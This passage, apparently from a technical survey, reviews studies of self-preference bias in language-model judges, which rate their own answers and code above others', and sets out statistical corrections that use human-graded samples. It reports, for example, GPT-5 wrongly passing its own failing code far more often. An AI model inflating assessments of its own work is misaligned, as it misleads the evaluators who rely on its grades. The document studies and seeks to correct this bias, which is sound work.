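Even an improvement as small as 0.15 places can change the order, because several of the models are close together. The full panel of eight ranks Sol fourth, with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. Without each model's own vote, Sonnet moves ahead, with 4.47 to Sol's 4.67. Both models benefit from voting for themselves, but Sol benefits more. If all eight had the same bias, their votes for themselves would not change the order.

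The figure of 0.15 leaves out the effect of the sibling's vote. The average model gains (1.39 + 1.16)/8, or about 0.32 places, from having itself and its sibling among the eight judges, compared with a panel of judges from other families only. Evaluators can remove this advantage by ignoring both votes when they compute a model's average. But each model then has a slightly different panel, so a strict or eccentric judge affects some models and not others.

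Few medical studies use panels. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that only 18 of 134 studies combined several judgments into one, and some of those may have used repeated runs of the same model. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134. The two OpenAI models in Ansari and colleagues' test had the largest biases, but most of the earlier studies used older models such as GPT-4o, whose bias may differ.

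A larger panel also does little about mistakes that its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. He compared their errors with the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

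n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. On one set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Adding judges reduces the weight of each model's vote for itself, but if most of the panel wrongly prefers long answers, those answers will still rank too high.

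### Without a clinician's ranking

The outside judges in the medical study are also language models, so the bias of 1.22 places measures disagreement with other models rather than error. If an answer is short but correct, and only the model that wrote it rates it highly, the bias would be positive even though the outside judges were wrong. Such cases are unlikely to explain the results for all eight models, but they could explain part of the result for any one of them. Ansari and colleagues have begun a review by physicians but have not finished it.

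The outside judges' preference for their own answers also inflates the measure a little. If every judge ranks its own answer x places higher than a neutral ranking would, each outside judge pushes the other seven answers down by x/7 places on average. The measured bias is then x + x/7, so a measured bias of 1.22 corresponds to about 1.07 places of real self-promotion.

The best available comparison with clinicians comes from the study that introduced the 620 questions, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 149 physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers. The table shows Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the physicians', averaged over the same five criteria.

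| Judge | Average tau with physicians |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |
| All three combined | −0.067 |

The physicians rated GPT-5.5 lowest on every criterion, but as a judge GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Combining the three judges gave a worse ranking than using either Gemini or Claude alone. These values are rough because four systems form only six pairs per criterion, but they give little reason to substitute a panel of models for physicians.

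The physicians' ratings have weaknesses too. Their agreement with one another was modest, and OpenEvidence, which came first, ran the survey and paid the participants, although none of the study's authors work for it. Answer length may also have affected the result. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and the physicians rated it much better on accuracy when its answer was longer. But *The Unreliable Judges*, which compared 71 human experts with six language models as graders, found that length influenced only the models' scores. The models still gave long answers high scores when the researchers paired those answers with the wrong questions.

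Outside medicine, researchers have measured self-preference against human ratings. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected human scores for 5,364 answers from nine models and estimated how much higher each judge scored its own answers than other models' answers that people had scored equally. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which also subtracts the preferences of unrelated judges, found a positive bias for most pairs of related judges and models.

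## Self-preference when quality is held equal or the criteria are objective

Answer Rank Bias, the measure from the medical study, accounts for the possibility that a model prefers its own answers because they are better, but it can't show which judges are right. Other researchers have tested this possibility using questions with known answers, pairs of answers with equal scores, and criteria that a program can check. In most of these tests, the bias is smaller than in the raw figures, and some judges even prefer other models' answers. But in several tests, the strongest judges still clearly prefer their own.

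### Better answers or biased judges

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies couldn't separate bias from quality because they used tasks with no correct answer, such as summarizing news. Chen and Wei's team instead used math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

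The models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. They were also better at picking the correct answer. On math problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favor their own answers mostly because those answers are correct.

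When Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs in which its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on the math problems and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Weaker models tended to do this less often.

Both results can hold because Qwen2.5-72B was rarely the one that answered wrongly. Suppose a judge is compared with a weak rival on 100 questions that only one of them answered correctly. The judge answered 96 of these correctly and votes for itself on all 96. On the other four, it votes for itself 86% of the time, or about 3.4 times. So 96 of its 99.4 votes for itself, or 96.5%, are correct.

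Against an equally good rival, the same judge would be right on 50 questions and wrong on 50. If it still voted for itself on 86% of the questions it got wrong, it would vote for itself 50 + 43 = 93 times, although the two models are tied. The quality objection would then explain most self-preference when a strong model judges weak ones, but little of it when the models are close. A leaderboard depends most on a judge's accuracy in close comparisons.

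### Biased or just unable to tell

A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution. It might choose its own wrong answer by guessing, and it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Their measure is

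excess self-preference = probability of a vote for the judge's own inferior answer − probability of a vote for another model's inferior answer

They applied it to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured. In 44% of the experiments, the corrected bias was zero or negative.

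The average doesn't show the pattern among judges of different sizes. The table covers six Qwen2.5 models that judged answers to AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions. A majority vote of three other language models determined which answer was inferior.

| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
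| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge voted for inferior answers about half the time, as expected by chance, whether the answers were its own or another model's. The largest judge made far fewer mistakes, but it voted for its own inferior answers about twice as often as for other models' (22.3% against 10.4%). Uncertainty therefore explains all the apparent bias of the weak judges but only about half that of the strongest one.

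The correction can overstate or understate self-preference. It matches answers on whether they lost, not on how badly, so a strong model's losing answers may be better than the substitutes and deserve more votes. The matching also doesn't depend on who wrote the substitute. If it came from the judge's own family, subtracting it would also remove any bias toward the family.

### Pairs of answers with equal scores

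In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to hold quality constant on open-ended requests. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval instructions. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25 on each of five dimensions: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Yang and colleagues treated two answers to the same instruction as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

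Each of the 20 models then judged pairs made up of its own answer and an equally good one. It saw every pair twice, in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. An unbiased judge wouldn't reach 50% on this measure, because it would sometimes just pick whichever answer came first. The researchers therefore had each judge compare pairs of equally good answers by other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The bias is

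self-preference bias = share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer both times − share of other models' pairs in which it chooses the target both times

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, so its bias is 30.7 points. Yang and colleagues also checked whether the judges could recognize large quality differences, using 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. The table lists the 13 models that chose the higher-scoring answer in at least 80 of these pairs. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

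| Judge | Chooses itself | Chooses the target | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
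| Kimi Linear 48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −4.3 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. The average bias is less than two points, so the main finding is how much the judges differ from one another.

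The baseline that Yang and colleagues use probably doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as favoring long answers, though they say it does. By their definition, the baseline includes every pair twice, once with each answer as the target, so a judge that always picks the longer answer will choose the target in exactly half of these cases. If that judge also writes the longest answers, it will choose its own answer every time, and its measured bias will be 50 points even if it has no special preference for its own work. The baseline does correct for judges whose choices change when the order of the answers changes.

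A capable judge isn't necessarily a fair one. In the published figures, the correlation between a model's bias and its ability to recognize the better answer is only about 0.17, which isn't distinguishable from zero with 20 models. The size of the bias, ignoring its direction, averages 13 points for the 13 capable judges and 8 for the other seven. The capable judges therefore look less fair, but this is partly because poor judges have less room to show a bias. DeepSeek-R1, which recognized the better answer in only 55 of the 100 pairs, rarely gave the same verdict in both orders, so it could hardly favor any model consistently.

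### Who decided that the answers were equal

The test again depends on reference models, because scores from GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro determine which answers count as equal in quality. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the 0.25-point limit for calling two answers equal. Averaging their scores reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

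Because scores are noisy, answers with equal scores can still differ in quality. If a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer both score 8, the weak model's score is more likely to be too high, and the strong model's answer is probably a little better. A strong judge could then have a good reason to prefer its own answer, and a weak judge could have a good reason to prefer its rival's. This might explain some of the results, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Yang and colleagues describe its answers as high-quality, yet it has the largest negative bias of all.

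To check the automatic rule against human judgment, the researchers had three experts sort 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. The experts' majority view agreed with the rule about whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. Agreement would probably be higher on other pairs, since the check concentrated on those with close scores, but the close pairs are the ones the bias measure uses.

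The two largest biases changed little as Yang and colleagues varied the limit from 0 to 0.75 points. LongCat's stayed between 27 and 34 points, and Claude's between −20 and −23. Their results by task type are less reliable because two tables in the paper contradict each other. For example, Gemma 3 27B's bias on writing tasks is −12 points in one and +11.7 in the other.

### Grading one dimension at a time

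Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by asking judges to decide which answer was better on each of the five dimensions before choosing an overall winner. The idea is that a familiar style might sway an overall impression more easily than a narrow judgment about accuracy or logic.

They tested this on the four models with the largest positive biases, and the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9. The average reduction for the other three must have been between about 10% and 19%, depending on how they calculated the overall average. The published prompt limits the judge's output to one final letter, so the judge never writes down its five separate choices. Even so, the bias fell for all four models, and the judges remained about as good at recognizing large differences in quality.

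### Criteria that a program can check

Evaluators can narrow the judge's task further by replacing overall grades with a list of yes-or-no criteria, which is one kind of rubric. In the medical study, removing a rubric made little difference to the bias, but that rubric used scores for broad qualities such as clinical utility. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested objective criteria in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

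Twelve models from five families each served as both author and judge. One set of criteria came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the judge predicted whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests. A program had already determined the right verdict in every case.

Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

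| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures wrongly passed | Other families' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

Eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two of them significantly. GPT-5's ratio on that benchmark was 1.5, based on just seven errors in 32 failures.

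The effect on scores is smaller than the ratio of 20 suggests. GPT-5's code failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged 128 of those to be passes. That would raise its pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, from about 94% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 853 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed about 6% of them, which would raise Sonnet's pass rate by 0.9 points. GPT-5's net advantage over Sonnet is therefore about 1.3 points.

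A strong programmer's mistakes are also harder to spot than a weak one's. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as gpt-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3-235B's. These estimates are rough because each comparison uses fewer than 250 tests, but all are well above 1.

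This is the same kind of control that Roytburg and colleagues used, but here a large excess remains. GPT-5 could be recognizing its own code and favoring it, or it may misinterpret a problem the same way when grading as it did when writing the program. The effect on a leaderboard is the same in both cases, because the judge misses mistakes in its own programs.

On IFEval, self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria or gave a single score. Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging all of them together, which gives little support to the idea behind Yang and colleagues' remedy. But the judges in Yang's study compared two answers, so the results don't directly conflict.

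### How far benchmark scores and ranks move

Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by people. Many of the criteria require judgment, such as whether an answer communicates well. A program can't check these, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models, one from each family, as the reference. To compare judges fairly, they subtracted each judge's average leniency from its scores.

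After this adjustment, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the reference did on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. For the other ten judges, the difference ranged from −2.1 to +2.6 points, so most of them had little effect on their own scores.

The paper doesn't report changes in rank, but its figures allow an estimate if the two sets of scores use the same weighting. The table adds Gemma 3 4B's deviations to the reference scores for six of the 12 models.

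| Model | Reference score | Rank | Estimated score from Gemma 3 4B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 1 | 58.7 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 63.0 | 2 | 66.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.5 | 3 | 55.2 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 4 | 64.4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | 5 | 65.7 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 10 | 58.6 | 5 |

If Gemma 3 4B were the judge, it would rise from tenth place to fifth, almost level with GPT-5. Few evaluators would choose such a small model as a judge. GPT-5 is a more realistic choice. Its bias wouldn't change its rank, because it already comes first, but would widen its lead over the next model from about 8 points to 14. Among models a few points apart, a bonus of 4.6 points could easily decide the order.

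The reference hides some of the bias. One of its five votes belongs to gpt-oss-120B, which had a ratio of exactly 1.0 on HealthBench and so appeared unbiased. Removing its family's vote from the reference raised that ratio to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67.

### Telling the judge whose work it is

In these tests the judges weren't told who wrote each answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) studied what happens when they are. To rule out any influence from writing style, the researchers had the judges rate selections from a fixed list instead of model-written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the 300 selections on a scale from 1 to 7.

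Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than the others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the judges rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias vary by judge.

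The second experiment used pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one another model's. Each selection was then labeled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the selection's actual source had no significant effect. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "your own" label, and six both raised their ratings for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

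A smaller test with 90 research proposals found a weaker effect. The "your own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty ratings by 0.24, but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12.

This seems to contradict the medical study, in which showing the models' names slightly reduced the bias. But a judge can use a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol to recognize its own answer only if it knows that the name is its own, and a model's reputation can also affect the scores. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with three commercial judges in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Hiding authorship is still sensible, since it removes the effect of labels and takes almost no effort.

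### Bias toward related models

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can read images. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 pictures and then scored all 54,000 captions, with and without human-written captions as references. The researchers put every judge's scores on a common scale, then measured how many standard deviations each judge scored each caption writer above or below the average of the 12 judges.

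All 12 models scored their own captions above that average. When the judges also saw human captions, the excess ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B scored its own captions much higher than the other judges did, compared with how much those judges differed from one another. These figures measure how unusual a judge's score is, not how many points it adds to a benchmark score.

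Some judges also favored related models. Four of the 12 models are built on Qwen language models, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another were above average. LLaVA-1.5 scored two of its successors 1.3 and 1.4 standard deviations above average. Both successors use material from earlier LLaVA models, and one reuses part of LLaVA-1.5. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favored each other, and Koyama and colleagues couldn't determine why.

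Pombal and colleagues found the same on programming tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 1.7 times as likely to pass code that had failed the tests when it came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as when it came from other model families, the same ratio as for its own code. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio was higher for GPT-5's code (9.0) than for its own (6.0). These results fit the medical study's estimate that a model's sibling gives it most of the advantage that the model gives itself.

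Excluding a judge's own family may not be enough, because models from different companies can be related through their training data. Pombal and colleagues cite *Preference Leakage* (2025), which found that judges favor models trained on text the judges had generated. A developer who trains a new model on GPT-5's answers might gain an advantage on any benchmark that GPT-5 judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test, but warns that the bias may persist because different models learn from overlapping texts.

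### Where the studies agree and conflict

The most consistent finding is that choosing the strongest available judge doesn't prevent self-preference, although it generally reduces errors. Qwen2.5-72B was among the judges most likely to favor their own wrong answers, and excess self-preference among Qwen2.5 judges grew with model size. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code and also the most biased.

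The bias was more common in some studies than in others. Every model favored itself in the medical and image studies, but nearly half of Yang and colleagues' judges favored other models. Some of this variation comes from the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored other models' answers to everyday requests in Yang and colleagues' study, showed no bias on IFEval, and favored its own code on LiveCodeBench. Gemma 3 27B strongly favored itself on everyday requests but hardly at all on code. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's bias on one benchmark applies to another.

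The cause of the bias is also unsettled. Awuni and colleagues found that familiar wording accounted for much of the family preference they measured. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference remained on LiveCodeBench even among the answers each judge found most predictable. Judges on that benchmark were biased toward answers they identified as their own (a ratio of 1.88) and against those they didn't (0.72). Chae and colleagues' results with story elements fit either explanation, because their design removed both the wording and the most obvious clues to authorship.

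Asking the judge to reason before it decides has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that long written reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit after their correction, Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly, and Pombal and colleagues saw no improvement on IFEval when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer. These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly makes judges more accurate. A more accurate judge accepts fewer wrong answers from any author, including itself, so it scores better on Chen and colleagues' measure. The other three studies measure how much a judge favors its own answers over other models' answers, and that difference can stay the same while both error rates fall.

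## Correcting a model's grades with a small human-graded sample

Many of the judges in the last section favored their own answers, but evaluators can still use a biased judge if they measure the bias and subtract it. When a judge grades every answer, the error under the filling formula from the first section is the difference between the judge's average grade and the average grade people would have given. Evaluators can estimate this difference by having people grade a random sample of the same answers.

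### Why human grades are necessary

Some evaluators try to remove a judge's bias without human grades, for example by adding a term for wordiness to a Bradley–Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's bias toward wordy answers from their quality. If we lower the estimated quality of every wordy answer by one point and raise the judge's assumed bonus for wordiness by one point, the predicted result of every comparison stays the same, so we can't find out which version is right by collecting more comparisons.

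The software still produces a "debiased" ranking, but that ranking depends on wordy answers being no better than short ones. In tests that Xu and colleagues designed to make this true, the correction helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the true top five answers. On two existing datasets, it made the results worse. To tell whether the assumption holds, evaluators need outside information, such as a few trusted human grades or the same content written at two lengths.

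### The prediction-powered estimate

The standard correction, called prediction-powered inference, is

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the human-graded sample

If the sample is random, the judge's average on it is expected to equal the judge's average on all the answers. The two cancel in the corrected estimate and leave the average human grade, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is useless. For example, a judge that passes every answer gives a pass rate of 100%. The correction subtracts the share of the sample that people failed, which leaves the human pass rate on the sample.

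Suppose a judge model passes 78% of system A's answers and 74% of system B's. People grade 200 random answers from each system and find that the model overrated A by 9 points and B by 2. The corrected scores are 69% for A and 72% for B, so B now ranks above A.

The new order is uncertain too. Suppose a pass counts as 1, a fail counts as 0, and the differences between human and judge grades have a standard deviation of 0.4, which means that the two grades disagree on about one answer in six. If the judge has graded so many answers that its own average is nearly exact, each corrected score has a standard error of 0.4/√200, or 2.8 points. The gap between the systems has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4 points, so B's lead of 3 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 11. People would have to grade about 1,400 answers per system for a 3-point lead to be statistically significant.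 The 200 grades are enough to show that the judge overrates A, because the 9-point difference is more than three standard errors.

With human grades alone, the standard error of the gap would have been 4.6 points. Adding the judge's grades therefore reduced the error as much as about 60 extra human grades per system would have.

Evaluators can do better by giving the judge less weight:

corrected score = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

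Setting w to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. In the example it is between 0.6 and 0.7, which makes the estimate from 200 human grades about as precise as one from 307 human grades without the judge. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a related method that adjusts its reliance on the judge as evidence comes in and reverts to human data if the judge is too inaccurate.

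### What goes wrong if the sample isn't random

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that random sampling makes the human grades missing completely at random, the safest of the three kinds of missingness. Without random sampling, the correction can fail. Suppose the judge overrates A's long answers, which are 30% of its answers, by 20 points and its short ones by 4.3, for an average of 9. If the graders save time by reading only short answers, the correction subtracts 4.3 points instead of 9. A's corrected score is then 73.7% instead of 69%, and A moves back ahead of B.

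Answers don't all need the same chance of being graded by a person, but evaluators have to know the chance for each one. They could have people grade a random half of the long answers and a random tenth of the short ones, then count each graded long answer twice and each graded short one ten times. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses this idea to plan studies, with more human grades for the kinds of answers on which the judge predicts those grades poorly.

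Evaluators also can't reuse one system's correction for another. Subtracting B's 2-point correction from A's score would give 76%, and A would wrongly stay in the lead. Each new system on a leaderboard therefore needs its own human grades.

### Gains in model evaluation

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, tested the method on datasets where they had all the true labels. They hid most of the labels, estimated the models' scores from the rest, and calculated how many labels the classical method would have needed for the same precision.

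In the first test, five image-recognition models in effect graded themselves, because each model's confidence in an answer was used as the estimated probability that the answer was right. The correction made the true labels as useful as about 50% more labels would have been without it. The gain was similar for seven models that predict the effects of protein mutations, but only when the weight given to the judge was tuned. With the judge at full weight, the estimates were worse than those from the experimental data alone.

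The gain was smaller for chatbots. Using 16,000 human votes on 20 language models from Chatbot Arena, Boyeau and colleagues found that adding GPT-4o mini as a judge increased the effective sample size of the human votes by 20% to 25%. Across all the judges they tried, the increase was 20% to 35%, which means 200 human votes combined with a judge's grades gave estimates as precise as 240 to 270 human votes alone.

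### A limit of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how large the gain can be. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. If grades are pass or fail and people grade a random sample, no unbiased method can make n human grades worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

however many answers the judge grades. They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people on at least half the answers, but on no larger a share than the system gets right. In that case n human grades are worth at most 2n, so the judge can save at most half of them.

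A judge that passes every answer agrees with people exactly as often as the system is right. The condition therefore covers any judge that agrees with people no more often than that, and it covers more judges as systems improve. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge fails all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, the same as a judge that passes everything, and half of its fails are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human grades combined with the judge's grades are worth at most 180 human grades alone.

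The limit is higher for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum for the prediction-powered estimate rises from two to four. This could happen on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. But a judge that is more accurate than the system doesn't necessarily save much human grading. In the example with systems A and B, the judge agrees with people on about 83% of answers, well above either system's score, yet the human grades are worth only about 1.5 times their number.

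Dorner and colleagues found similar results on real benchmarks. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as judge on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the factor approached two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of pass or fail grades helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for a stronger one.

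The study also shows why uncorrected scores can be misleading even when agreement is high. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, so it agrees with the judge on 95. A better model gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, so it agrees on only 85. The judge ranks the better model lower because it counts each improvement as a mistake. This is the most extreme form of the pull towards the reference. It completely reverses the ranking whenever every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge gets right.

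*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) used simulations to find when a judge is worth using. It recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes a set of human grades worth about 1.5 times as many. Under the conditions of the limit, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, which leaves a narrow range, from 0.4 to 0.5, for judges testing the best systems.

Adding more judges is unlikely to widen that range much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the spread of labels from 32 models with the spread of human labels on sentence pairs that many people had labeled. The panel of models matched the human spread about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels per item. By the paper's extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would match it no better than four human labels per item.

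### A dispute over which correction to use

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argue for a different correction. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails:

corrected score = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Their reason is that evaluators often reuse an old human-graded set whose share of good answers differs from the new test's. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. In the old set, 70% of answers are good and the judge passes 72%, so it seems to overrate by 2 points. In the new test, 50% are good and the judge passes 60%. The prediction-powered estimate subtracts 2 points and gives 58%, which is 8 points too high. The error-rate formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1),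 which is the correct 50%.

When the human sample comes from the test itself, the prediction-powered estimate is more precise. Chen and colleagues proved that its variance is strictly smaller in large samples, and that with the best weight no other method does better on pass-or-fail grades. The table applies the formulas to systems A and B, again assuming the judge has graded a very large number of answers.

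| Method, with 200 human grades per system | Standard error of the gap | Equivalent number of human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 4.6 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 4.0 | 260 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 3.7 | 307 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 6.2 | 108 |

In this example, the error-rate correction is worse than ignoring the judge. This also explains why two findings about Chatbot Arena seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges would give more precise results there than human grading alone, while Boyeau's team found gains with every judge it tried. Lee's finding applies only to the error-rate correction, which, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, can beat human grading alone only when both are above about 85%. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

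The error-rate correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the old set and the new test. Self-preference breaks this assumption. GPT-5 missed a far larger share of the failures in its own code than in other models' code, so correcting its grades with a specificity measured on other models' code would leave most of its bias in place. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the error rates vary between kinds of output, but evaluators who suspect self-preference still need human grades of the judge's own answers. Since they need those grades anyway, they can sample the answers at random from the new test and use the more precise method.

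### Using the judge to choose what people grade

The limit of two assumes that people grade a simple random sample. Evaluators can also use the judge's scores to choose which answers people grade. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score, drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged only the human grades. None of the judge's grades enter the average, so its biases can't skew the estimate.

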